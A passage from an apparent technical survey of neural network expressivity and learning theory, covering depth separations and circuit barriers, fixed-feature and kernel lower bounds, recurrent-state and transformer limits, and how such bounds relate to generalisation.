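Nobody has proved a better-behaved version of the last row, and *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) gives a reason. It proves that a well-behaved depth separation for ReLU networks would solve open problems about threshold circuits, which are networks with binary inputs in which every unit, including the output, is a threshold unit. Computer scientists have tried for decades to show that deeper threshold circuits can compute functions that shallower ones of polynomial size cannot.

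Let k ≥ 4 and k′ > k be fixed depths. Suppose that depth-k′ networks of polynomial width can approximate a target to any loss of the form one over a polynomial, while depth-k networks of polynomial width cannot. Then some Boolean function has threshold circuits of polynomial size at depth 3k′ + 1 but none at depth k − 2. The theorem assumes that

- the target's values are at most polynomial in d, up to a negligible error,
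- nearly all of the probability lies within a polynomial distance of the origin,
- the density of each coordinate, given the others, is nearly always at most polynomial.

The proof converts most of the deeper network into a threshold circuit. It first rounds each input coordinate to a grid with polynomially many points. Rounding rarely changes the output much, because inputs rarely fall where the network is steep. As one coordinate varies, the network is piecewise linear with polynomially many pieces, say P, and one can clip its values to [−B, B]. A piece with slope above s is then at most 2B/s long, so the steep pieces have a total length of at most 2BP/s. If the density is at most M, an input lands on one of them with probability at most 2BPM/s, which is small for large s. A fine enough grid also makes it unlikely that rounding moves an input across a steep piece.

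When the inputs come from a grid, weights with polynomially many bits are enough, and a threshold circuit can do the network's arithmetic in binary. This gives a network of depth 3k′ + 3 whose layers, except the first and last, form a threshold circuit. If every such circuit had an equivalent of depth k − 2 and polynomial size, replacing the circuit with its equivalent would give a depth-k network for the target, which contradicts the assumption.

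The consequences of a separation depend on the depth k of the shallower network. For k = 4, a separation would show that threshold circuits of some larger constant depth are stronger than depth-2 circuits with arbitrary weights. Computer scientists have proved this only for depth-2 circuits with weights of polynomial size. For k = 5, it would show the same for depth 3, which is another long-standing open problem. For k ≥ 6, it would separate threshold circuits of depth 4 or more from deeper ones, and there is a further obstacle to proving that.

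Razborov and Rudich identified that obstacle in 1997. Most known proofs that a function is hard for some class of circuits also yield an efficient test that accepts many random functions and rejects every function the class computes. If the class can compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, such a test cannot exist. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute functions that researchers believe are pseudorandom. A separation at k ≥ 6 would therefore need a proof that does not yield such a test, and very few proofs of that kind are known for circuits.

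Safran's hierarchy avoids the barrier because all its inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. Rescaling them to fit in the unit ball would make the radius bounded but the density exponentially large, so the third assumption would fail instead.

The construction behind the barrier also shows that large weights can save at most a constant factor in depth. Under the same assumptions, if a depth-k network with polynomial width and arbitrary weights approximates a target, so does a network of depth 3k + 3 with polynomial width and polynomial weights. This factor is still too large for comparing depth 2 with depth 3, because replacing a depth-2 network that has large weights with one that has polynomial weights could take up to nine layers.

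### What would settle the dispute

The most accessible test is a separation of depth 4 from depth 3 with polynomial radius and slope. Vardi and Shamir's theorem starts at k = 4, so as far as anyone knows, such a separation would not solve a major circuit problem. It would show that exponential scale isn't needed beyond depth 2. It would also require a new kind of target, because Vardi and Shamir show that for radial targets under radial distributions, constant depths above 3 have no advantage over depth 3. The same is true of targets that depend on a single coordinate, such as Telgarsky's sawtooth.

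At depth 2, no one has yet proved a separation on the unit ball with constant slope, constant loss and unlimited weights. The proof by Safran, Reichman and Valiant needs its limit on weights because it relies on the circuit theorem, which has been proved only for bounded weights. Removing the limit would require extending that theorem to arbitrary weights or finding a proof that doesn't use circuits.

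A theorem in the other direction could show that scale was the cause, but it would have to prove that depth-3 networks of polynomial width can approximate everything that deeper networks of fixed depth and polynomial width compute, for all distributions and targets that meet the three assumptions above. Hsu and colleagues took a step towards this, but their result covers only uniform inputs, targets of constant slope and a constant loss.

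When the shallower of the two networks being compared has depth 4 or more, the question of whether extra depth helps is unlikely to be settled soon. Even a true well-behaved separation would be very hard to prove, so the lack of a proven one is weak evidence that depth doesn't help.

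## Whether the class in the theorem contains the trained network

A lower bound applies only to functions in the network class that the theorem covers, even when the bound is large and the data distribution is natural. People often apply such bounds to systems outside that class. The clearest cases involve fixed features, where training adjusts only the coefficients of functions chosen in advance.

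### Counting dimensions

The earlier bound of 1 − D/2ⁿ for parities and D fixed features is one case of a more general count. Let φ₁, …, φ_N be targets with mean square 1 that are uncorrelated under the data distribution, so that E[φᵢφⱼ] = 0 whenever i ≠ j. A linear method, as Hsu (2025) defines it in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, commits to a space W of predictors before it learns anything about the target. Suppose W has dimension n, and let u₁, …, u_n be a basis of uncorrelated functions with mean square 1. The best predictor of φᵢ in W is the projection of φᵢ onto W, and its loss is

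1 − (E[u₁φᵢ]² + … + E[u_nφᵢ]²).

Now add the losses over all N targets. For any one basis function u_k, the terms E[u_kφ₁]², …, E[u_kφ_N]² are the squared lengths of its components along N perpendicular directions, so they sum to at most E[u_k²] = 1. The n basis functions together reduce the total loss by at most n, which gives

average loss ≥ 1 − n/N.

Twenty bits have 1,140 three-bit parities, all uncorrelated under uniform inputs. With 100 fixed features, the average loss over these parities is at least 1 − 100/1,140 = 0.912, compared with 1 for the zero prediction. Reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 1,026 features. These bounds hold for any fixed features, including the outputs of a deep network with random weights. But they apply only to the average over all 1,140 parities, and one feature is enough for any single parity that the designer knows in advance.

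The same count limits kernel methods. Given examples x₁, …, x_n, a kernel method predicts with a sum α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_nK(x, x_n), where K is a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The labels affect only the coefficients, so the predictor lies in a space of dimension at most n. With 100 examples, every kernel method therefore has an average loss of at least 0.912 on the three-bit parities. Hsu points out that the bound still holds if the method chooses its inputs, provided it does so before seeing any labels. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) shows that if a method uses q features and n examples, the smaller of the two numbers sets the limit.

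The data are again sufficient, since 20 random examples rule out every wrong candidate among the 1,140 with a probability of about 99.9%. Kamath and colleagues note that linear predictors can also avoid the limit with a different penalty on their coefficients. If every candidate is used as a feature, penalising the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of the sum of their squares is enough to learn any finite family. The predictor is still linear in fixed features, but it no longer has to lie in the space that the examples span.

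Hsu traces the counting argument to a lemma in Andrew Barron's 1993 paper on sigmoidal networks. Barron considered functions on a d-dimensional cube whose Fourier transforms have a bounded average frequency. A depth-2 network with n units can approximate any of them with a square loss of order 1/n. With n fixed basis functions, the loss on the worst function is at least of order n^(−2/d). The proof uses cosines as the hard functions. About mᵈ of them have frequencies up to m in each coordinate, and their amplitudes must shrink as 1/m to stay in the family. Taking twice as many cosines as basis functions makes m roughly n^(1/d), and the average loss is then at least half the cosines' mean square, which is of order 1/m². In 20 dimensions, halving this lower bound takes about a thousand times as many basis functions. A network halves its guaranteed loss by doubling its units, because each unit's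 weights can be chosen to match a frequency in the target function.

### A single neuron

Fixed features can also fail on a target that consists of one ReLU unit. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, take standard Gaussian inputs and the target max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ + b), where w has length d³. For some bias b of size at most 6d⁴ + 1, a combination of random features with a loss of 1/50 or less needs either exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients. The proof resembles the one for biased nearest-neighbour targets in attention. About 6d² such neurons with the same w add up to a rapidly oscillating wave, which the features miss, so they must also miss at least one of the neurons. Kamath and colleagues removed the condition on the coefficients by applying a dimension count to many nearly uncorrelated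 functions. In their version, the number of features alone must be exponential for any loss below 1/2. (They define square loss with a factor of 1/2, so their own threshold is 1/4.)

These losses are tiny compared with the variance of the targets. At d = 100, a neuron with a weight vector of length d³ and no bias has a variance of about 3.4 × 10¹¹, and a loss of 1/50 is about 6 parts in 10¹⁴ of that. The theorems don't specify the bias that makes a neuron hard to learn, so the exact ratio could be different, but they clearly concern very steep neurons and very high relative accuracy.

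The number of random features needed to approximate a neuron of ordinary slope grows only polynomially with the dimension d. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) study inputs that are uniform on a sphere of radius √d. If the number of random features lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), their best combination fits only the target's polynomial part of degree up to ℓ. This holds for each target separately, so it is stronger than a bound for a family of targets. For max(0, x₁), fitting the linear part leaves about 27% of the variance, and also fitting the quadratic part leaves about 3%. At d = 100, a few thousand random features should therefore reach the first level, and a few hundred thousand the second. The theorem is asymptotic, but the paper's simulations agree with it at around d = 100.

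### Features that change during training

All these proofs require the features to be independent of the target. When gradient descent trains the first layer, the features depend on the labels, so the network is no longer a linear method even though its architecture is the same.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, calculate how much difference this makes for quadratic targets and Gaussian inputs. Consider the sum of xᵢ² − 1 over a tenth of the d coordinates, and a depth-2 network with d/10 squaring units. Their formulas give the following shares of the target's variance that remain as loss when d is large:

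- 99% if the hidden units are random and training adjusts only the output weights,
- 82% for the tangent model, which uses the network's derivatives at its random starting weights as features,
- 0% for the fully trained network.

The tangent model has as many free coefficients as the network has first-layer weights, but it can fit the target only along the units' random initial directions. Full training turns the units towards the directions that matter for the target. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that, in this setting, stochastic gradient descent reaches the lowest loss in the network class in the limit of small steps and long training. With d or more units, the tangent model also fits every quadratic, so the gap disappears for quadratic targets.

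Gradient descent can learn a single neuron with a bias, but the guarantees don't cover every steep neuron in the lower bounds. When Yehudai and Shamir contrasted their bound with the success of gradient descent, the known guarantees covered only neurons without a bias, and their bound needs one. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) then showed that a bias makes training harder. If the inputs fill a small ball and the initial bias is random, the neuron outputs zero on every input with probability close to one half. Its gradient is then zero, so training never changes it. The paper also proves that gradient descent does learn a neuron with a bias under suitable assumptions about the inputs and the initialization.

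For sparse parities, a short calculation shows how training finds features that a fixed list lacks. Take the target x₁x₂x₃ on 20 uniform bits and a single unit max(0, x₁ + … + x₂₀). The derivative of the unit's correlation with the target, with respect to the weight on xⱼ, is

E[x₁x₂x₃ · xⱼ · 1(x₁ + … + x₂₀ > 0)],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If j is 1, 2 or 3, then xⱼ cancels one factor and leaves a product of two bits, and the expectation is 0.0046. For the other 17 weights there is a product of four bits, and the expectation is −0.0008. One exact gradient therefore separates the relevant bits from the rest. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves a general version, in which the gradient of one neuron identifies any parity of k bits if the error in each entry is less than half the gap between the two values.

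The gap is small, however. By a rough estimate, detecting it reliably in all 20 weights takes about half a million examples, far more than the 1,140 that would suffice to fit all the parities by least squares. The trained network needs fewer hidden units, since four ReLUs can represent the target, but at this size it may not need fewer examples. It is also still subject to the limits on statistical queries. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that many kinds of network learn k-bit parities on n bits in a number of steps close to the n^(Ω(k)) that those limits require. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), the test error of networks trained on such parities by noisy gradient descent dropped from high to low once the training set was large enough, and moderate noise reduced the number of examples needed.

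### When a trained network behaves like a kernel

Some trained networks do stay close to a fixed-feature model. Write θ for the weights and θ₀ for their starting values. If training moves the weights only slightly, then

g(x; θ) ≈ g(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇g(x; θ₀)⟩,

where ∇ takes derivatives with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ, and its features ∇g(x; θ₀) don't depend on the labels. This happens when the network is very wide, the starting weights have a standard random scale and training is short enough. Each weight then needs to move only a little, because so many contribute to the output.

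One guarantee in Yehudai and Shamir's paper requires at least 640,000 hidden units and 400 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ to match a combination of random features to within a loss of 0.1, with the other constants set to 1. The first layer barely changes under these conditions.

In this regime, the kernel bounds apply to the trained network however many layers it has. With the usual Gaussian initialization, the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network treats all directions alike. *Linearized two-layers neural networks* shows that on the sphere, no such kernel can fit more than the target's linear part if the number of examples is well below d². At d = 1,000, this would include a training set of 100,000 examples. The limit comes from how the network is trained, and the same architecture could avoid it with a smaller initialization scale or larger weight changes. Ghorbani and colleagues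 note that experiments have given conflicting results on how much of real networks' performance this regime explains.

### Recurrent models and the size of the state

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state of fixed size, which it updates after each item. State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks whose update is affine in the state for any given input. Anything the model later uses about earlier items has to fit in the state, which allows another counting argument.

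Suppose the model reads m random bits with values ±1, then a random position q, and must output the bit at that position. Let the state hold B bits of information, and let μ be the mean of the requested bit given the state. The best output is μ, with a loss of 1 − E[μ²]. A state that shifts the mean of a fair bit from 0 to μ carries at least μ²/(2 ln 2) bits of information about it. Because the m bits are independent, the information about all of them adds up to at most B. Averaging over positions gives

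population square loss ≥ 1 − 1.39 · B/m.

With 1,000 bits to remember and a 100-bit state, the loss is at least 0.86, whatever the update rule. But large models can have much larger states. A state of a million 16-bit numbers could in principle store about 960,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so this bound does not limit a model with that much state at common context lengths.

The order of the input also matters, because if the query came first, the state would need only enough bits to hold the position and the answer. Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, use this to compare models that mix recurrent layers with attention over a limited window. In their simplest task, the model reads m − 1 items, then a query, then a long run of blanks before it must answer. If attention comes first, it can find the item while the list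 is still in its window, and the recurrent layer has to carry only about log m bits across the blanks. If the recurrent layer comes first, it has to carry on the order of m bits. Trained models matched the prediction on a related retrieval task, where the favoured order reached perfect accuracy and the next best order, with the same memory budget, stayed below 0.5.

Expressivity predicted much less in Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*. They trained recurrent models to track a running parity, a running count modulo 6 and the order of three objects under repeated rearrangement. Training sequences had up to 60 steps, and test sequences had up to 1,000. The table gives the longest test length at which one-layer and then two-layer models reached at least 90% accuracy, after a search over training settings. "Failed" means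 training did not converge.

| Model | Parity | Count modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUSSM (affine) | 1,000 / failed | 200 / 100 | failed / failed |
| Mamba-3 (affine) | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | failed / 60 |
| Token-gated network (affine) | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh network (not affine) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Earlier theorems show that AUSSM, a state-space model with complex-valued rotations, can represent parity and counting modulo 6. In practice, it stopped counting correctly after about 200 steps, and its two-layer version did not learn parity at all.

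Chung and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to accumulating errors. Suppose a series of inputs should leave every state unchanged, as swapping the same two objects twice does, and let the model's combined update be h → Ah + b. If this update maps two states c and c′ exactly to themselves, then Ac + b = c and Ac′ + b = c′, so A(c − c′) = c − c′. The update therefore cannot shrink an error in the direction from one state to another, and small errors accumulate until the states become indistinguishable. A non-linear update can move a slightly wrong state back toward the correct one.

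The two experiments are compatible. Cooper and colleagues' bound implies that certain models lack the memory for a task, and those models failed at it. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the theorems showed only that suitable weights exist, and training often did not find weights that worked on long sequences. Expressivity results predict failure more reliably than success.

### Written reasoning and external memory

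Adding layers enlarges the network class, and a second attention layer is enough to remove the two-candidate bound for low-rank heads. A language model can also enlarge its class without adding weights, by writing intermediate steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) define this formally in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The transformer reads a string, outputs one token, and appends that token to the string. It repeats this f(n) times for an input of length n before giving its answer. They report that transformers with this ability are strictly more powerful than those without it.

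One attention layer with k heads cannot compute the parity of k + 1 bits in a single pass. If the model may write tokens, it can write x₁x₂, multiply that by x₃, write the result, and continue to the last bit. Apart from finding the next bit, each step is a parity of two bits. For a parity of 50 bits, the single-pass theorem still applies to each of the 49 steps but gives no limit on the final answer. Training may also become easier if the data include the running products, because the label for each written token is then a two-bit parity and the model does not have to learn the 50-bit parity from final answers alone.

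External memory has a similar effect on the recurrent bound. If the model can write to a file and read it back, B has to include the file. If it can reread the input after seeing the query, its state doesn't have to hold the list, so the bound no longer applies. A model that can run code can compute parity with a short program, so a theorem about its attention layers is irrelevant to the result.

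Some limits still hold when the model writes intermediate steps. If each of 32 attention layers sees only the current token and the 4,095 before it, nothing more than 131,040 positions back can influence the output. Predicting a random ±1 token further back than that gives a population square loss of at least 1, which is the loss from always predicting zero. Writing more tokens after the input doesn't help, because they are even further from that token. The model would have to copy the information forward while still processing the input, or use an external memory.

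### Bounds for transformers of realistic size

The window example gives a population square loss bound, though a trivial one, for a deep transformer of realistic size. The recall argument gives another, with the weights in place of the state and the input string in place of the query. Suppose the target assigns a random label of ±1 to each of the 2⁵⁰ strings of 50 bits, and a model has 100 billion weights of 16 bits each. With B = 1.6 × 10¹² and m = 2⁵⁰, the average loss over such targets is at least 0.998. This holds for every architecture and training method, and also for a model that reasons in steps, because its weights still determine its answers. But nobody expects a model to learn a random table, so the bound doesn't help judge whether a model can learn a structured task.

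Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove a bound on a structured task for models of any fixed depth. The models predict noisy linear functions of earlier inputs, and in the relevant case they have to find the right earlier input by its content. Regret is the total square loss over T predictions minus that of the best possible predictor. For linear attention, which omits the softmax, regret grows in proportion to T at every width and context length, so the average excess loss stays above a positive constant. Without the softmax, D layers compute a polynomial of degree at most 3^D in the inputs, and they cannot single out one earlier input sharply.

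This bound does not hold for softmax attention, and state-space models with sigmoid gates need exponentially greater width to avoid it. The theorem therefore covers many layers but not the kind of attention that current language models use. Arda and colleagues also tested LLaMA-type transformers and Mamba-2, and found the same differences they had proved for simpler models.

Extending such results to ordinary transformers may be very hard. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that lower bounds for transformers in which every position can attend to every other would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth symmetric circuits, a breakthrough in complexity theory. This obstacle doesn't apply directly to language models, because they usually let each position attend only to earlier ones, which makes them weaker when they answer in a single pass.

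## What a lower bound says about generalisation

A lower bound on population square loss for a class of networks is also a lower bound on the expected test loss of every trained network in the class, for any number of training examples. The generalisation gap is the expected test loss minus the average training loss. When a network fits its training data exactly, its training loss is zero, so the gap equals the expected test loss and is at least as large as the bound.

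Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, doubt that depth separations matter much here. They argue that what a network can represent on a finite sample is more relevant in practice than what it can represent over the whole domain. A depth-2 ReLU network with n hidden units can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs, so depth 2 is enough on a finite sample. The theorem is correct, but a network can fit every training example and still fail on the task.

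### Fitting every example and failing on new ones

To fit n distinct inputs z₁, …, zₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, choose a direction a for which the numbers tᵢ = ⟨a, zᵢ⟩ all differ. Almost every direction works. Number the inputs so that t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, and place thresholds between them, with b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ < … < bₙ < tₙ. The network is

g(x) = w₁ max(0, ⟨a, x⟩ − b₁) + … + wₙ max(0, ⟨a, x⟩ − bₙ).

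At z₁ only the first unit is active, so setting w₁ = y₁/(t₁ − b₁) gives the right output. At z₂ only the first two units are active, and w₁ is already fixed, so the right choice of w₂ corrects the output. Each further example activates one more unit, whose weight corrects the output there without changing the outputs at earlier examples.

For the target from Safran's depth hierarchy with k = 2 and d = 20, every depth-2 network of width up to 2²⁰/40, or 26,214, has a population square loss of at least 1/24, which is half the loss of the best constant. The data distribution has a density, so the examples are distinct with probability 1. For any n up to 26,214, a network of width n can therefore reach zero training loss on n examples, and every network of that width that does so has a generalisation gap of at least 1/24. The bound is higher for narrower networks. A network with 1,000 units that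 fits 1,000 examples exactly has a gap of at least 0.0817, or 98% of the best constant's loss.

The lower bound holds for every choice of weights, so it does not come from a shortage of data. A learner with no prior information about the target would probably do badly anyway, because a sample of 26,214 examples falls in at most 2.5% of the 2²⁰ small cubes that support the distribution.

The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the training loss and the generalisation gap, and how the sum divides between them depends on the number of examples. With few examples, the training loss can be zero, and the failure appears only in testing. With enough examples that training and test loss nearly agree, the training loss must also be close to 1/24 or higher. A perfect fit to a small training set is therefore not evidence against a lower bound. A network that cannot fit even a small training set may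 have a different problem. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that transformers trained on parity failed to fit their training data. They attribute this to optimisation, although several theories had predicted the failure from limits on what transformers can express.

Depth 3 removes the lower bound but not the risk of memorising. A depth-3 network can compute the same memorising function g by passing it through two more units, since g = max(0, g) − max(0, −g). A network that is wide enough to represent the target exactly therefore also has weights that fit up to 26,214 examples and still have a test loss of at least 1/24. Its approximation error is zero, but whether it generalises depends on which weights training finds. (Safran's theorem bounds the width of the depth-3 network by Cd⁴, which is 160,000C at d = 20. Even with C = 1,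 the depth-2 requirement exceeds this width only from d = 24.)

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how much the gap between training and test performance can vary within one architecture. They trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a data set with ten classes, without data augmentation or weight decay. With the true labels, it classified every training image and 86% of the test images correctly. When they replaced the labels with random ones and retrained it, it again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 10%, the level of random guessing. The architecture and training settings were the same in both runs, so neither explains the difference.

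### Zero approximation error and exponentially many examples

An architecture can have a small approximation error for a target and still need a large sample to learn it. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) prove this for depth-2 networks of unlimited width in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. Such networks have zero approximation error for every continuous target on a bounded region, but they need exponentially many examples to learn some of these targets when training favours small weights.

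The learner minimises the training loss plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, as networks trained with weight decay do. Each input consists of two independent random unit vectors x and x′ in d dimensions, and the target is a triangle wave of √d⟨x, x′⟩, with 3d cycles between −1 and 1 and the value zero outside that range. For large d, the results are:

- At depth 2, the expected population square loss is at least 0.0001 if the sample has fewer than 2^(C₁d) examples, for a fixed constant C₁ > 0. This holds even if someone picks the best λ by looking at the population loss.
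- At depth 3, a sample of order d¹⁵ log(1/δ)/ε² is enough for a loss of at most ε with probability 1 − δ.

The depth-2 proof converts a lower bound on width into a lower bound on the size of the weights. Let R be half the sum of a network's squared weights. Parkinson and colleagues show that a depth-2 network of any width lies within root-mean-square distance η of one with about 3R²/η² units, so a network with small R is nearly the same as a narrow one. Daniely's argument shows that narrow depth-2 networks cannot approximate this target. Networks with small R therefore cannot either, and a loss below about 0.00027 requires R to be exponential in d.

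Memorising the training examples requires a much lower cost than approximating the target. With probability at least 1/2, some depth-2 network fits all m examples at a cost of at most 32√2 · m^((d+3)/(d−1)), which is nearly proportional to m in high dimension. At d = 100 and a million examples, this bound is about 80 million. The learner never returns a network with a higher cost than the memorising network, which already has zero training loss. Unless m is exponential in d, the learner's network therefore has too low a cost to approximate the target.

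At depth 3, the first hidden layer approximates the inner product and the second computes the wave, which gives a network with cost of order d^(5/2). For networks of cost R, the gap between training and population loss is at most of order R³√(log(1/δ)/m). Substituting d^(5/2) for R shows that, for fixed δ, a sample size m of order d¹⁵ is enough to keep this gap below a fixed level.

These guarantees are asymptotic, like most of the separations in earlier sections. By a rough calculation, the target's variance is about 0.23, so the depth-2 bound of 0.0001 is 0.04% of the trivial prediction's loss. Even with C₁ and the other constants set to 1, the depth-3 guarantee at ε = 0.0001 requires fewer examples than the depth-2 bound only when d exceeds about 130. Parkinson and colleagues expect that both results could be sharper. They also note that the target oscillates faster as d grows, and that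 they do not consider whether an optimiser would find the minimisers they study.

They also prove that the reverse separation is impossible in this setting. If the depth-2 rule learns a family of targets from a number of examples polynomial in d, so does the depth-3 rule. Success at depth 2 with m examples implies that some network of cost roughly m approximates the target, because the learned network never has a higher cost than the network that memorises the examples. Adding a layer that copies its input turns this approximating network into a depth-3 network of similar cost, so the generalisation bound for depth 3 applies. The number of examples that bound requires grows at least as fast as m⁶. For a target that takes 10,000 examples at depth 2, the depth-3 guarantee requires of the order of 10²⁴ examples, so the result does not show that depth 3 is as good in practice, even though the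 growth is polynomial.

### A different test distribution

A lower bound under one data distribution need not hold under another, as Safran's target shows. On each of the 2²⁰ cubes, the target equals 1 − |u|, where u is a rescaled input coordinate, and two ReLU units compute that function exactly. The approximation error of narrow depth-2 networks is therefore zero when inputs come from only one cube, but at least 1/24 when they come from all the cubes.

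In the token-selection task, test sequences can be longer than any in training, so they have probability zero under the training distribution. The lower bound for fully connected networks with T = 200 concerns sequences of exactly 200 tokens, because such a network cannot accept longer ones. Wang and colleagues study a transformer that accepts longer sequences, and they prove that if its loss is at most ε at length T₁, its loss at a greater length T₂ is at most a constant times (T₂/T₁)²ε. This guarantee holds up to a maximum length, which the position codes must be long enough to support. The proof relies on the particular solution that gradient descent finds and on drawing fresh random position codes throughout training.

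The trained weights compare a position's code with the query's code and use nothing else about the position, so they also work for codes that never appeared in training. But a longer sequence has more wrong tokens, which draw attention away from the correct ones. Treating the codes as exactly orthogonal gives a rough estimate of this effect for the weights at the end of the training run described earlier. At 200 tokens, half the square loss was 0.010, with 53% of the attention on the three correct tokens. The same weights give 0.021 at 250 tokens. At 400 tokens, attention on the correct tokens falls to 36% and half the loss is about 0.10, ten times its value at 200 but still far below the 0.83 from predicting zero. With further training, the loss goes to zero at every length.

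Wang and colleagues trained on sequences of 200 tokens and tested on 250, 300, 350 and 400. With fresh codes at each step, the test loss approached zero at all four lengths after about 10,000 steps. With one fixed set of codes, it did not approach zero at any length, probably because training had adapted the weights to the overlaps among those codes. Therefore, neither a low loss at 200 tokens nor an architecture's ability to represent the task at both lengths guarantees a low loss at 250.

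### Large errors at rare inputs

A network with a small population square loss can still make large errors on rare inputs, even on the training distribution. Berner and colleagues derive their lower bound on the number of samples that any method needs for uniform accuracy from this possibility.

Suppose a learner sees a million values of a function on the unit cube in 15 dimensions. Cutting each side of the cube into three equal parts gives 3¹⁵ (about 14.3 million) cells, so at least 93% of them contain no sample, however the sample points are chosen. A ReLU network can compute a bump that is positive inside one empty cell and zero everywhere else, and the learner can't distinguish this bump from the zero function using its samples. If the bump has height 1 and the learner predicts zero, the largest error is 1, but the population square loss under uniform inputs is below 10⁻⁷.

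The height of the bump depends on the weights. If every layer's weight matrix and bias vector have norm at most c, and the target may be any ReLU network with L ≥ 3 layers of width up to 3d, guaranteeing an error of at most ε at every input takes at least

(c^L / (768dε))^d

samples. For d = 10, L = 10, c = 3 and ε = 0.01, that is about 7 × 10²⁸. For L = 5 and c = 2 the expression in brackets is below one, and the bound is empty. The theorem therefore needs networks that can be very steep. In the first case their slopes can reach about 59,000.

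Berner and colleagues compared average and largest errors in 8,640 training runs in which one network learned to imitate another network with random weights. In one dimension, the largest error almost stopped falling as the number of samples grew. In one example with 100 samples, the largest error was about seven times the root-mean-square error because the target had narrow spikes between the samples. They left open whether typical targets are as hard to learn as the worst ones in their theorem. Knowing more about the target can remove the difficulty. For example, if the target is a polynomial in one variable of degree below m, its values at m different points determine it everywhere.

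### Guarantees derived from expressivity

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 start from a network that represents the target and derive a number of training examples sufficient to learn it. Each adds an assumption about how training selects a network from those that fit the data.

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, study depth-2 classifiers with all weights between −1 and 1. Suppose one of width W₀ gives every input the correct sign with an output of size at least c. Then any network of width W > W₀ that minimises the cross-entropy loss on N examples has an error rate of at most order

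W₀/(cW) + d(W₀ + c)√(log 4d) / (c√N) + √(log(2/δ)/N)

with probability 1 − δ, for d inputs and ReLU units. Extra width helps because a wide network can hold many copies of the small one and add their outputs, which makes the correct answers more decisive. Minimising cross-entropy rewards this, so the minimiser cannot merely memorise.

With W₀ = 100, d = 20, c = 1 and constants of 1, keeping the second term below 0.1 requires about 1.8 billion examples. The bound also assumes that training reaches the minimum loss or comes within a fixed factor of it.

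The same paper shows that the choice of loss matters. For square loss, Yu and colleagues construct a distribution on which, for any number of examples, some minimiser of the training loss is no better than chance once the network is wide enough. This is possible because a network that fits the training labels exactly has the lowest possible training loss, whatever it outputs on other inputs. Minimising cross-entropy can also give poor accuracy if the network is too small. For some distributions with outliers, a network in the class has 99% accuracy, but with enough data every minimiser has at most 60%, because fitting the outliers makes it misclassify ordinary inputs.

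A poor match between architecture and target can also raise the number of examples needed. Yu and colleagues place n points evenly along a line, with labels that alternate between 1 and −1. ReLU networks need at least n/2 hidden units to classify all the points, and with 100 examples at n = 1,000, some minimiser has an accuracy of at most 70%. If the designer instead chooses an activation with the right period, sin(πz), one unit can represent the labels, and with 99% probability every minimiser of width two or more classifies all 1,000 points correctly after 31 examples.

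*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the number of examples a transformer needs from C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. A transformer can carry out any such program. The learner picks each weight at random from Q allowed values, and redraws all the weights until the network fits every example. If a large transformer implements the program whenever M of its weights have particular values, a random draw implements it with probability at least Q^(−M). About (M log Q)/ε examples are then enough for an error rate of ε. M grows in proportion to the transformer's width, whereas the total number of weights grows with the square of the width.

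One example is a program with seven operations and nine variables that checks whether parentheses balance. For a seven-layer transformer of width 512 with 16-bit weights, M is at least about 330,000, and an error rate of 1% requires at least 370 million examples. Finding the weights by random guessing could take around 10^(1,600,000) attempts. The theorem therefore applies to gradient descent only if the networks it finds are distributed among those that fit the examples much as they would be under random guessing.

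In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) replace random guessing with a preference for small, stable weights. They construct a transformer that computes a sum of parities, and bound its weight norm and its sharpness, which measures how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly. If a trained network fits the data and its norm and sharpness are no higher than the construction's, they can bound its population loss, but only with Gaussian noise added to its weights. In their experiments, trained networks had norms and sharpness about a hundred times lower than the construction's.

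The number of examples needed to make the bound informative depends on how much of the bound is proved. For ten two-bit parities on 20 bits, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 examples when Lintilhac and Shaikh measure one of its terms numerically on the construction. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, nearly 2,000 times the number of possible inputs.

None of these three guarantees covers sequences longer than those in training. For transformers with fixed-precision weights, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) accounts for both the number and the length of the training strings. For a fixed number of training tokens, using longer strings can be exponentially more efficient than using more strings.

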